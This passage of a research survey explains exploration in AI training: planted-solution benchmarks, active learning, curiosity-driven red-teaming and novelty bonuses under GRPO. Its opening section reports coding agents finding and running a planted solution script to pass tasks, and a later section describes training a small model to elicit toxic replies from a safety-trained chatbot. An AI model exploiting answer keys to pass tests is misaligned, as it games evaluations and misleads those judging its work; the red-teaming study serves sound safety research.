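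| Benchmark | Solution came into view | Agent opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% of attempts | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | 6% at most |

The ranges cover OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the description of the solution command in 97.5% of attempts but called it in only 0.5%. Its success rate still rose by 2.6 points after the team added the solution. Such rare calls can account for only about half a point of that rise, so differences of about two points in these benchmarks may be noise. On Terminal-Bench, where the model used the solution much more often, its success rate rose from 44.5% to 55.9%.

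When an agent finds a solution and doesn't use it, inattention seems a likelier explanation than good behavior. Engländer and colleagues had a language model read what the agents wrote after seeing the solution, and it found no case in which an agent avoided the solution because it suspected a trap. Typically, the agent's reasoning didn't mention the solution at all. When the team put the solution in the prompt or in the agent's first reasoning step, the agents used it and solved far more tasks. Agents also used the solution more often when they had more room to think. On Terminal-Bench, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of discovered solutions it acted on from 18% to 46%. However, written reasoning isn't a complete record of why a model acts, and training against cheating could leave a habit that never shows up in the text.

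An instruction to explore before acting also helped, and raised success on the original benchmarks by an average of 2.6 points. In one of the paper's experiments, giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool raised their success on SWE-Bench, with or without the planted solution, but made them less likely to use a solution they had found. An agent can therefore become more accurate at its usual work while paying less attention to surprises, which contradicts the paper's claim that optimising for environmental curiosity consistently improves performance.

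### What narrow training changes

The team also fine-tuned Command A Reasoning on two sets of its successful attempts. One covered a broad range of command-line tasks similar to Terminal-Bench, and the other covered only AppWorld, whose tasks the team regards as a narrow subset of that range. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the solution present in the environment. The third column of figures is the second divided by the first.

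| Test and training data | Saw solution | Used solution | Used it, if seen | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, broad training | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% | 34.5% | 69.0% |
| AppWorld, narrow training | 98.4% | 3.7% | 4% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Terminal-Bench, broad training | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% | 45.1% | 83.3% |
| Terminal-Bench, narrow training | 65.6% | 40.8% | 62% | 44.6% | 80.0% |

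On AppWorld, narrow training raised accuracy by almost ten points but lowered pass@10 by about three. This resembles the reversal that Yue and colleagues found after RLVR, although here the training was supervised and both models compared were fine-tuned. The same reversal appeared on the original AppWorld tasks, so the planted solution didn't cause it.

On Terminal-Bench, the two models had almost the same accuracy but behaved differently. The narrowly trained model used the solution less often, almost entirely because it saw the solution less often. When they did see it, both models acted on it about equally often. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained model saw the solution more often but was less likely to act on it. Narrow training therefore reduced curiosity in two ways, as the model searched less effectively in unfamiliar environments and responded less often to surprises in familiar ones.

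Training in the right domain can help if the data are varied enough. A version trained on software bugs used the planted solution in 21% of SWE-Bench attempts, compared with 15% for a version with broad command-line training. On Terminal-Bench, the version trained on software bugs had the lower rate, 47.5% compared with 50.3%. The SWE-Bench figures come from a single run.

Engländer and colleagues suspect that the training examples cause the problem. In successful demonstrations, each tool returns roughly what the agent expected, so a model that imitates these demonstrations learns to fetch specific information and never has to change its plan. They tried three ways of building surprises into supervised training, including removing and restoring files partway through a task, but none increased how often the agent used the solutions it discovered.

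The experiments did not include an exploration reward, but the results suggest that the choice of bonus would matter a great deal. A bonus for new observations would reward the agent as soon as solution.sh appeared in a directory listing, whether or not the agent opened it. Agents already see the solution most of the time, so this bonus would probably change little. A bonus for information gain would at least reward opening the file, though it might reward opening any other unread file just as much.

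As with useful searches, an accuracy reward can teach agents to act on surprises only if some rollouts already do so. At the 37% rate on Terminal-Bench, about 98% of groups of eight rollouts would include at least one that used the solution, compared with only 4% at AppWorld's 0.5% rate. Developers wouldn't want to train agents to look for answer keys, but the same calculation applies to a useful error message or a half-finished function that an agent tends to overlook.

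### Thirty hours without a task

MIT researchers let AI agents explore without any reward. Digital Trends reports that they placed 13 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 alone on separate virtual islands for 30 hours each, with a few objects and no instructions. Each island reset every hour, but the agents kept their memory of earlier sessions. They stacked blocks, invented games and set themselves challenges. One found that throwing a rock hard enough produced extra cubes, which it arranged into constellations.

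When the researchers later gave the agents specific tasks, the agents with island experience did better than fresh copies of the same model. The experienced agents did worse after the researchers deleted parts of their memory logs.

This is evidence that free exploration can produce useful notes. It is little evidence about exploration rewards, because the experiment didn't train the model's weights, and an agent that lost its notes would lose everything it had learned. The fresh copies also had no practice, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of free play from the benefit of spending 30 hours on the island. Separating them would require a third group of agents that spent the same 30 hours on assigned tasks and kept their own notes.

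## Choosing unknown cases to label and test

A learner can explore by trying different answers or actions, or by choosing which cases people label for it. Developers use the second approach, called active learning, when examples are plentiful but labels are expensive, as in medical imaging. Testers use similar methods to search for cases where a finished system fails.

### How active learning picks cases

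Developers begin with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled cases. They train the model on the labelled set, score every case in the pool with a selection rule, have people label the highest-scoring cases, and train again with the new labels. They repeat this until the labelling budget runs out.

Uncertainty sampling picks the cases the model is least sure about. It has three common versions, where p₁ is the probability of the model's most likely label and p₂ is that of the runner-up:

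- Least-confidence sampling picks the case with the lowest p₁.
- Margin sampling picks the case with the smallest gap, p₁ − p₂.
- Entropy sampling picks the case whose label probabilities have the highest entropy.

All three versions pick the same case when there are only two possible labels, but they can differ when there are more. Suppose the model gives the three possible labels probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% for case A, and 45%, 30% and 25% for case B. Margin sampling picks A because its top two labels are tied, while least-confidence and entropy sampling pick B.

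Disagreement sampling compares several versions of a model. A well-known method, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), creates them by switching off random parts of one network:

**score = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions**

If one version gives a photo a 99% chance of showing a cat and another gives it 1%, the average is 50% and the score is 0.693 − 0.056 ≈ 0.64. If both versions give 50%, the average is the same but the score is zero. Uncertainty sampling based on the average would rank these photos equally. BALD selects the photo on which the versions disagree, for the same reason that a disagreement bonus gives almost no reward for coin flips.

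Diversity sampling looks for cases unlike those that already have labels. Core-Set selection, for example, tries to leave every case in the pool close to a labelled one. A simple method is to repeatedly label the case farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour. The distances come from the model's internal representations, so the method can miss differences that the model doesn't represent.

### Spending 200 labels

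If 100 cases in a pool of 10,000 (1%) belong to a rare group, labeling 200 cases chosen at random finds two rare cases on average, with a 13% chance of finding none.

Uncertainty sampling does much better if the model's confidence is low on the rare group. Suppose the 400 cases with the lowest confidence include 80 rare ones, spread evenly. The 200 labels then cover 40 rare cases, twenty times as many as random choice would find.

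Suppose the model has learned a rule that works on the common cases but gets every rare case wrong with 99% confidence. If there is budget to label 200 cases, and at least 200 common cases have lower confidence, uncertainty sampling finds no rare cases. Retraining on the new labels gives the model no direct evidence against its rule, so the next round will probably miss the rare cases too. Disagreement sampling also fails if every version of the model has learned the same rule. Diversity sampling may still find the rare cases if they look unusual in the model's representations.

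These rare cases are unknown unknowns, which the model gets wrong even though it is confident. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) describes how ordinary labelling misses such cases, because a person checks a photo only when the model is uncertain whether it shows, for example, a cat.

### Rare cases that a model flags

*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) found that pretrained models can be unsure about the cases that are useful to label. In one experiment, a model classified birds in edited photographs as landbirds or waterbirds. In the training data, 95% of landbirds appeared on land and 95% of waterbirds on water, so a model could do well on that data using only the background. In the test photos, the background matched the bird only half the time.

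The team compared least-confidence sampling with random choice, using an image model pretrained on a large set of labelled photos. Least-confidence sampling picked birds on the wrong background far more often than random choice would have. This raised accuracy by 11 points overall and by about 25 points on the mismatched photos. Tamkin and colleagues ran the same comparison on three other tasks:

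| Task | Gain in accuracy over random choice | Saving in labels |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds and waterbirds | 11 points | 5 times fewer |
| Animals in photos from wildlife cameras | 9 points | 1.8 times fewer |
| Whether a photo contains a person, when people usually appear near buildings | 2 points | 1.6 times fewer |
| Star ratings of Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 1 point | 1.3 times fewer |

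The saving is the reduction in labels needed to reach the final accuracy of random choice. On the bird photos, the benefit grew as mismatched backgrounds became rarer, but a selection rule can only find such photos if the pool contains some.

Without pretraining, active learning either didn't help or did harm. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes features such as the bird and its background easier to separate. Their evidence is modest. A simple classifier identified the combination of bird and background 40% of the time from the pretrained model's representations, compared with 31% from an untrained model's and 25% by guessing. Even with pretraining, active learning did no better than random choice, and sometimes worse, on tissue samples and satellite images, which were very different from the pretraining photos.

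*Plex* (2022) supports the main result. With its largest pretraining dataset, margin sampling matched the best accuracy of random selection with about 30% fewer labels. *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021) tested a different selection method on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, and found that using a pretrained model to choose the images usually made the results worse. However, the pretrained model only chose the images, and a different network learned from them without pretraining. The chosen images may have been less informative for that second network.

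### Uncertain cases that a model can't learn

A selection rule can also waste labels on cases that are too hard. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active learning methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about photographs. Across five models and four datasets, the methods generally did no better than random choice, and some did worse, even with a model pretrained on images and text.

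To find out why, the team trained a model on the whole pool and tracked the probability it gave the correct answer to each question. For 25–30% of the questions, this probability stayed low throughout training. The researchers examined 100 such questions from each of two datasets, and all fell into a few recognisable groups. Some required reading text in the photo or knowing outside facts. Others required several steps of reasoning or were ambiguous, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects.

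The active learning methods picked these questions first and moved on to easier ones only as the hard ones ran out. If the pool of 10,000 similarly contained 3,000 cases that the model finds confusing and can't learn, random choice would use about 60 of the 200 labels on them, while uncertainty sampling could use all 200.

BALD should in principle avoid merely ambiguous questions, but it didn't help here. Its versions of the model disagree about anything they haven't learned, including things they never will learn. Core-Set selection had a related problem because the hard questions always looked different from the labeled ones.

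When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half the pool, mostly hard questions, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random choice. This result is good evidence that the hard questions caused the failure, but removing them isn't a practical remedy because identifying them required labels for the whole pool.

Whether a case is unlearnable also depends on the model. Current models can often read text in photographs, so those questions might now be worth labelling. The question about the crowded shelf would remain ambiguous for any model.

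### Choosing cases for language models

Uncertainty sampling works only if a model is less confident about its errors than about its correct answers. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the model's written confidence barely distinguished the two after accuracy training. A developer who used that confidence to choose problems would find only slightly more errors than by choosing at random. Using token probabilities would work better.

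A reward for honest confidence, such as Damani and colleagues' RLCR, might therefore make active learning more effective. Neither team used the confidence scores to choose training cases, so this remains a prediction.

Developers who already have an answer key can avoid relying on confidence. Cai and colleagues used an answer key and the model's sampled answers to pick the few problems that a teacher model would solve. This method requires fewer written solutions, but it still needs an answer for every problem. The teacher's solutions and further training also contributed to the gain in coverage, so it is unclear how much came from the choice of problems.

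### Correcting the bias of chosen cases

The error rate on deliberately chosen cases is a biased estimate of how often a model fails. Suppose rare cases make up 1% of the total, and a model gets 80% of the rare cases and 5% of the common ones wrong. Its overall error rate is 5.75%. If a sampling method picks 40 rare cases and 160 common ones to label, at random within each group, the error rate among the labelled cases is about 20%.

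Weights can correct this. Rare cases make up 20% of the labels but 1% of the pool, so each rare case gets a weight of 1/20 = 0.05. Common cases make up 80% of the labels and 99% of the pool, so each common case gets a weight of 99/80 ≈ 1.24. The weighted error rate is (32 × 0.05 + 8 × 1.24)/200 ≈ 5.75%, which is the correct rate for the pool.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights for the usual situation, in which each label removes a case from the pool and the selection probabilities change as the model learns. With N cases in the pool and M labels in total, the weight of the m-th labelled case is

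**v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]**

Here q is the probability that the method picks that case at that step. Under random choice, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. A case with a higher q than this gets a smaller weight.

The correction works only if every remaining case has some chance of selection. A rule that always selects the cases the model is least confident about never selects the others, and weighting can't correct for their absence. If the model is confidently wrong about all 100 rare cases, the estimate omits those errors and understates the error rate by one percentage point.

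One solution is to pick some cases at random. If each pick in the 200-label example has a 10% chance of being random, every case can be selected and the estimate is right on average. But the estimate is still unreliable for a small group like the confidently wrong cases. About 82% of the time, the random picks include none of them. When they do include one, it gets a weight of about 10 and adds five points to the estimated error rate, although the whole group should add only one point.

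Correcting the bias doesn't always produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights improved linear regression but made no difference to small neural networks or made them slightly worse. A flexible network overfits its training cases, which makes its training error look too low, while active learning favours hard cases, which makes the error look too high. These two distortions partly cancel out, and the weights remove only the second. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the weights mainly for evaluating models and for training simple ones.

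The networks tested had only about 80,000 parameters and classified small images of digits and clothing, so the training result may not apply to language models. The argument for using weights in evaluation is more general, because evaluation doesn't involve fitting the model to the chosen cases.

### Paying people to find confident errors

If a model's confidence can't reveal an error, people can look for it directly. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, tested this on systems that keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. They estimated that fewer than 0.1% of web pages contained hate speech. At that rate, if a classifier were 95% accurate on each type of page, a random check of 20,000 pages would find about one hateful page it had missed and about 1,000 harmless pages it had wrongly flagged.

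The researchers paid online workers to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong, and other people checked the true labels. The first version of the task gave feedback too slowly. When the team added instant feedback, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find. Some also tried to cheat. The team then created a separate task for offensive pages that the classifier had missed and tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, paying 50 cents for the most confident errors and less for less confident ones.

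| Classifier | Errors among pages submitted by workers | Errors among sampled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | more than 25% | 16% |

The sample included equal numbers of pages from each confidence level, a method that finds more errors than purely random sampling. Even so, most of the errors in the sample were near misses. A quarter of the errors that workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had rated harmless with 100% confidence.

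These errors also followed patterns. A new model trained on some of the errors the workers found could classify the rest well, but it did poorly on the errors from the sampled pages. The workers had evidently found whole types of page that the original classifier missed.

The percentages don't show that paying workers is cheaper, because they leave out the time workers spent searching for pages. The method also can't estimate how common an error is, because Farquhar and colleagues' weights require the probability that a worker will find a particular page, which nobody knows.

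### Searching among confident predictions

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the search and left people only the job of labelling. Their method looks exclusively at cases the model is confident about, so it starts where uncertainty sampling would stop. It needs no access to the model's training data or internal workings:

1. Collect the cases to which the model confidently gives a particular label, such as "cat".
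2. Divide them into groups with similar features and similar confidence.
3. Ask a person to label one random case from each group.
4. Choose the next group by its past rate of errors plus a bonus for having few checks, label another case from it, and repeat.

Ignoring labelling costs and an adjustment for shrinking groups, the score in step 4 is

**score = errors found / checks in group + √(2 × ln(all checks) / checks in group)**

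Suppose ten checks in one group have found five errors and two checks in a second group have found none. The first group scores 0.5 + 0.70 = 1.20 and the second scores 0 + 1.58 = 1.58, so the method checks the second group next. This bonus, like the visit-count bonus for simulated agents, shrinks with the square root of the number of visits.

In one experiment, all the dogs in the training images were black and all the cats were other colours. The model learned to tell them apart by colour, so it labelled white and brown dogs as cats. The search checked many images from a group of white chihuahuas and a group of brown dogs, but few from a group of white cats, where the model was usually right. After subtracting labelling costs, its results were closer to those of an ideal search than the results of choosing at random, picking the least confident of these predictions, or picking the images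 least like the training data.

Lakkaraju and colleagues counted any prediction with confidence above 65% as confident, so the model was much less sure of some of these errors than of the 100% confidence errors in *Beat the Machine*. The method also assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can distinguish the clusters. Both assumptions held for the dogs because the team had removed whole colours from the training data. If confident errors were spread evenly across the groups, the search would do no better than random choice.

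*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) combines the two designs. It summarises the model's confident predictions as readable rules and gives these to workers as a challenge. The rules show workers where to look, and workers can draw on knowledge that isn't in the model's features.

### Rewarding a tester for new failures

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a system behave badly. Developers can train one language model to red-team another, and they face the same choice of objective as in ordinary training. A model rewarded only for finding failures can keep repeating the first one it finds, much as a worker in *Beat the Machine* could keep submitting the same type of page.

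*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) compared a tester rewarded only for failures with one also rewarded for novelty. An automatic classifier scored how toxic the target model's replies were. Both testers received this score, minus a penalty for drifting from natural language. The curious tester had three additional rewards: for randomness, for wording unlike its earlier tests, and for meaning unlike its earlier tests.

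When the target's task was to continue a text, the two testers got toxic replies at similar rates, but the curious tester's successful tests were much more varied. On two targets trained to follow instructions, the curious tester also found more failures. Hong and colleagues suggest that failures were harder to find on these targets, so exploration helped more. They ran each comparison with three random seeds.

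The entropy bonus made the tests only slightly more varied in meaning and no more varied in wording. Raising the sampling temperature helped, but much less than rewarding novelty. A more random tester can still return to the same few failures, which the novelty reward discourages by comparing each test with a record of all earlier tests.

The results are weaker evidence of coverage than of variety. Nobody knows the full set of inputs that cause failures, so the team couldn't measure what share each tester found. A few very different tests can score well on variety and still miss most failures. The two measures of variety, overlap in wording and similarity in meaning, also closely match what the curious tester received rewards for. But rewarding new wording alone also made the tests more varied in meaning, which partly answers this objection because that reward didn't measure meaning directly.

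Hong and colleagues also tried the curious tester on LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model that Meta had trained extensively to avoid toxic replies. In Meta's evaluation, 0% of its replies were toxic. The curious tester, which had only 137 million parameters, found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier marked as toxic. The team gives no count for a tester rewarded only for failures, so this result doesn't show how much the novelty reward contributed. The classifier may have been wrong about some of the replies. In one published example, the model answers a harmless question by falsely claiming that college football isn't a real activity, which few people would call toxic.

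## Errors that an exploration reward introduces

An exploration reward can cause errors of its own when it favors something new or surprising that doesn't help the learner get more answers right. In ordinary training, developers want correct outputs and value novelty only as a way of finding them. For a red-teaming model, though, strange inputs are often useful in themselves.

### Stuck in front of the static

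The best-known error caused by an exploration reward is the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent rewarded for surprise keeps watching a television that shows random static. Uncertainty sampling can similarly select questions for labeling that a model can't learn to answer.

Suppose the agent can either watch the television or try a panel of switches. Its prediction error for the switches starts at 8 and halves with each try, while its error for the television stays at 7. If the reward equals the error, the agent earns 8 from its first try of the switches but only 4 from its second, so from then on it always earns more by watching the television. If the reward equals the fall in error, the agent earns 4, 2 and 1 from its first three tries of the switches and nothing on average from the television, so it learns to predict the switches and then moves on to something else.

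The fall in error is hard to measure, however. The obvious method is to record the error on an observation, update the model, and check the error on the same observation again. Suppose a screen has 200 pixels, each black or white at random. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which gives an error of √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07. If one update moves each prediction 2% of the way towards the picture just shown, the error on that picture falls to 6.93 and the agent receives a reward of 0.14. The next picture is unrelated, so the agent has been rewarded without learning anything. The same update on a learnable picture with a remaining error of 2 would give a reward of only 0.04.

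Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, propose measuring progress over the whole of training. Ideally, the reward would be the total fall in error across everything the agent has seen, but recalculating this after every step would take far too long. They show that most of the terms cancel if the agent values later progress as much as immediate progress. For example, if the error on one observation goes from 7 to 5 to 4 to 1, the falls add up to 2 + 1 + 3 = 6, which is the first error minus the last. The reward for a visit then becomes

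**reward = current prediction error − error that will remain after training**

Nobody knows the second term in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the errors that remain after each update. For static, the estimate approaches 7.07 and the reward approaches zero. The critic's task is easier than predicting the pictures, because it only has to learn how hard each one is to predict.

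Bhaskara and Wang tested the idea in a grid of 900 cells. In one half, each cell always showed the same 200-pixel picture, and in the other half the pixels were random on every visit. The agents started on the boundary and took 35,000 steps. The table gives their models' final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs:

| Exploration reward | Final error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Surprise | 7.11 |
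| Random network distillation, applied to the pictures | 6.84 |
| Visit count | 5.59 |
| One-step fall in error | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise level supplied | 1.74 |

With the surprise reward, the agent's error was 7.11, no better than if it had predicted 0.5 for every pixel, so it had no useful knowledge of the learnable half. Random network distillation failed when it used the pictures, because static always looks new, but did well when it used positions. Rewarding the one-step fall in error was worse than moving at random, which Bhaskara and Wang attribute to the noise in a measurement based on a single observation. The reward for memorising the latest static may also contribute.

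The agent spent 70.9% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 42.6% for random movement and 95.3% for the version with the true noise level. Bhaskara overstates this result in a blog post, also called *Curiosity-Critic*, by saying that the agent learns to "almost entirely avoid" the noisy half. The agent's final error was about 21% lower than that of random movement. The gain is modest, but random movement is hard to beat in a small grid without obstacles. The method hasn't been tested on more complex tasks such as video games, and it wasn't compared with disagreement bonuses, which also discount noise but require several models.

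### How GRPO can reinforce the strangest wrong answer

A language model can always write something unfamiliar, so it can earn an exploration reward for text that is new but useless. This risk is especially high with plain GRPO on problems where every sampled answer is wrong.

Suppose all the answers in a group get the same task score r, and answer i also gets a bonus bᵢ with weight λ. If the bonuses have mean b̄ and standard deviation s, the rewards have mean r + λb̄ and standard deviation λs. With c as the small constant that prevents division by zero, GRPO calculates

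**advantage = (r + λbᵢ − r − λb̄) / (λs + c) = (bᵢ − b̄) / (s + c/λ)**

The task score drops out because it is the same for every answer. The weight appears only in c/λ, which is negligible unless λ is extremely small.

Take eight wrong answers, seven with a novelty bonus of 0.1 and one with 0.9. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation about 0.265. If c is 0.0001, the strangest answer gets these advantages:

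| Weight of the bonus | Plain GRPO | Without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2.64 | +0.35 |
| 0.01 | +2.55 | +0.007 |
| 0.001 | +1.92 | +0.0007 |
| 0.0001 | +0.55 | +0.00007 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a weight of 0.5, the strangest wrong answer gets almost exactly the same advantage as a lone correct answer among seven wrong ones. Cutting the weight to 0.01 barely changes this. Small differences in novelty also produce large advantages. If the strangest answer had a bonus of 0.11 instead of 0.9, its advantage at a weight of 0.5 would still be about 2.5.

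In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) confirmed the zero in the bottom row with a ten-step pilot run that gave every answer in a group the same reward. The gradient was zero at every step.

Lowering the weight therefore has the wrong effect, because it nearly removes the bonus from groups with correct answers but leaves it at almost full strength in groups with none. In the earlier group of eight with two correct answers, the unusual wrong answer had an advantage of +0.44 at a weight of 0.5. At a weight of 0.005, its advantage is −0.57, so training discourages it almost as much as the other wrong answers.

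This follows from arithmetic, and none of the bonus experiments above isolates its effect. DAPO's filter also avoids the problem if it discards all-wrong groups before novelty enters the calculation. Punjwani and Goldblum used that filter, so the instability they saw when they rewarded every answer probably had another cause, such as a large bonus in mixed groups.

### Three repairs

Developers can give the bonus only to correct answers, add it after GRPO has normalised the rewards, or cap it according to the task reward. These repairs work differently when all eight answers are wrong and when all eight are right. The table uses the same novelty values as before, with a weight of 0.5, and ignores the small constant:

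| Design | Strangest answer, all wrong | Strangest answer, all right |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for every answer, then normalisation | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| Bonus for correct answers only, then normalisation | 0 | +2.65 |
| Bonus for every answer, added after normalisation | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Cap at a third of the task reward, wrong answers score −1 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| Cap at a third of the task reward, wrong answers score 0 | 0 | +2.65 |
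| Cap at half the normalised advantage | 0 | 0 |

Giving the bonus only to correct answers still penalises common methods when every answer is right, unless developers add the bonus after normalisation, as Hu and colleagues do.

If wrong answers can earn the bonus, adding it after normalisation still favours the strangest one, but less strongly. With a weight of 0.01, that answer's advantage would be 0.009.

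Dai and colleagues cap the raw bonus, which helps when a group has both right and wrong answers, but not when every answer is wrong and scores −1. Cheng and colleagues cap the bonus at half the computed advantage. This is the safest design in the table, but the model learns nothing from problems it always fails.

### When more variety makes the output worse

Arabi and colleagues measured the harm from an entropy bonus on an unusual task, in which a model must draw one outcome from a distribution described in the prompt. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct is poor at this: given a prompt describing a coin that lands on heads 0.5% of the time, it assigned "Heads" a probability of 67.8%.

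The researchers measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. For the coin it is 0.673. They then subtracted the distance that a perfect sampler would show by chance over the same number of draws. These are the median errors, leaving out one family of distributions with many rare outcomes:

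| Training | Distributions used in training | Same families, new parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.477 | 0.483 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.663 | 0.730 |
| Reward for matching the target | 0.101 | 0.161 |

The entropy bonus made the model worse than no training. It rewards the model for spreading its probabilities regardless of the target, and an even split on the coin would still leave an error of 0.495.

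The successful reward also depends on how common an outcome is, but compares this with the target:

**reward = 2 × (target probability of the outcome − its share among the other answers)**

If 40 of the 63 other answers are "Heads", each "Heads" answer gets 2 × (0.005 − 0.635) = −1.26. An outcome loses reward only when it is more common than it should be.

The entropy run's only other reward was for producing a valid outcome, so the result shows that rewarding variety doesn't by itself lead to the right amount of it. An entropy bonus might not do the same damage alongside a reward for matching the target.

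Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, found that the same exploration method can help one model and harm another. Their method uses entropy to guide a search instead of rewarding it. The model writes several openings to a solution, and the search keeps six that differ from one another. When an attempt fails, the model tries again from the points in the text where it was least certain. The table compares this with ordinary independent attempts on 1,024 hard mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem:

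| Model | Independent attempts | Entropy-guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 90.0% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 91.2% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, after RLVR | 68.9% | 74.7% |
| OLMo-3 7B, base | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| OLMo-3 7B, instruction-tuned | 68.0% | 81.5% |
| OLMo-3 7B, after RLVR | 72.0% | 83.0% |
| Nemotron-3 30B, base | 92.8% | 77.3% |
| Nemotron-3 30B, post-trained | 49.9% | 64.4% |

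Search helped every post-trained model and harmed two of the three base models. It helped the third, OLMo, which is a clear exception to the paper's conclusion that this kind of search doesn't help base models. The large gain for the post-trained Nemotron is hard to interpret, because that model often ran out of tokens before finishing an answer.

Choraria and colleagues attribute the pattern to how varied each model's approaches already are. A base model tries many approaches, so repeated work on a few openings wastes attempts that could have gone to others. A post-trained model tries fewer approaches, so more work on each is worthwhile.

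In their mathematical model, the number of attempts a search can use for exploration depends on how often the best approach succeeds. Suppose the average success rate is 10%. If the best approach succeeds 20% of the time, a search with 16 attempts can use up to 8 of them to find that approach and still do better than independent sampling. If the best approach succeeds only 12% of the time, the search can use only 2. The calculation assumes that the search identifies the best approach when it finds it, which an entropy signal may not do.

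A smaller experiment used the search during training. Two versions of Qwen3-1.7B trained on hard mathematics problems, with these best accuracies on 128 held-out problems:

| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 27% | 16% |
| Post-trained | 37% | 61% | 59% |

The base model solved about 14 fewer problems, but the two-point difference for the post-trained model is too small to mean much. The team didn't tune the search for training, so better settings might reduce the drop.

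The study also found that base models' wrong solutions were more varied than their correct ones. A reward for variety could therefore push such a model towards a wider range of mistakes, unless the reward depends on correctness.

### Adjusting curiosity automatically

Developers were already looking for the right amount of exploration before these language-model studies. In 2022, researchers at MIT's Improbable AI Laboratory and Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory developed an algorithm that automatically raises and lowers an agent's curiosity. According to Analytics Insight, too much curiosity distracts an agent from good decisions, while too little stops it from finding them.

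Adjusting the weight automatically, or on a gradual decay schedule like those Dai and colleagues tested, would do little for plain GRPO when all the answers in a group are wrong.

### Keeping the bonus away from the final model

Punjwani and Goldblum avoid this problem by never giving the bonus to the model that people will use. Their method, Exploration-Distillation (ExpDis), starts with two copies of the same model:

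1. Train one copy, the explorer, with a novelty bonus for correct answers. The bonus applies random network distillation to the model's hidden states.
2. Collect the explorer's correct answers and discard any that are too long or repeat themselves. Keep the shortest one for each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. Fine-tune the other copy, the student, on these answers.
4. Train the student with DAPO on accuracy alone.
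5. Repeat the process, starting both copies from the new student and using a smaller bonus each time.

The explorer can become unreliable without directly damaging the student, because the two share only the selected answers. Developers can also run several explorers in parallel and combine their answers.

The main comparison gave ExpDis and DAPO the same number of reinforcement-learning updates, 300. ExpDis split them between explorer and student. The figures are average pass@1 and pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks:

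| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% / 73.8% | 61.1% / 79.9% | 28.0% / 56.5% |
| DAPO | 45.6% / 74.6% | 62.6% / 81.1% | 29.6% / 60.1% |
| DAPO with a direct bonus | 45.1% / 74.4% | 62.2% / 80.8% | 29.2% / 59.2% |
| DAPO, four times as long | 47.3% / 76.2% | 63.6% / 82.8% | 30.9% / 62.4% |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9% / 77.8% | 64.7% / 84.5% | 32.2% / 64.6% |
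| ExpDis, full method | 51.8% / 83.0% | 66.5% / 87.6% | 34.8% / 72.6% |

Adding the bonus directly to DAPO's reward lowered accuracy by about half a point on each model and didn't improve pass@64. It did increase variety, with Qwen3-1.7B averaging 9.4 different answers per problem on AIME 2024, up from 8.5 with plain DAPO. The direct bonus went only to correct answers, so restricting it that way doesn't prevent all the harm.

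ExpDis did better than DAPO on every model, even when DAPO trained for four times as long. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from novelty, because all the reported explorers had a bonus, with weights from 0.25 to 2. Testing an explorer without a bonus would show how much the student gains just from fine-tuning on short, correct answers before its own reinforcement learning.

Both the filtering and the student's reinforcement learning seem to matter. On AIME 2024, DAPO scored 50.1% and one round of ExpDis scored 52.8%, but ExpDis scored 49.8% when either step was removed. The test has only 30 problems, so these differences could easily be noise.

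Separating the explorer from the student also doesn't remove the need to choose a sensible bonus, because too large a bonus can make the student's answers less varied. On AIME 2024, an explorer with a bonus weight of 0.75 averaged 14.4 different answers per problem, and its student averaged 10.0. Raising the weight to 2 increased the explorer's average to 23.6 but lowered the student's to 7.9, below the original model's 8.9.

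### Testing for lost knowledge

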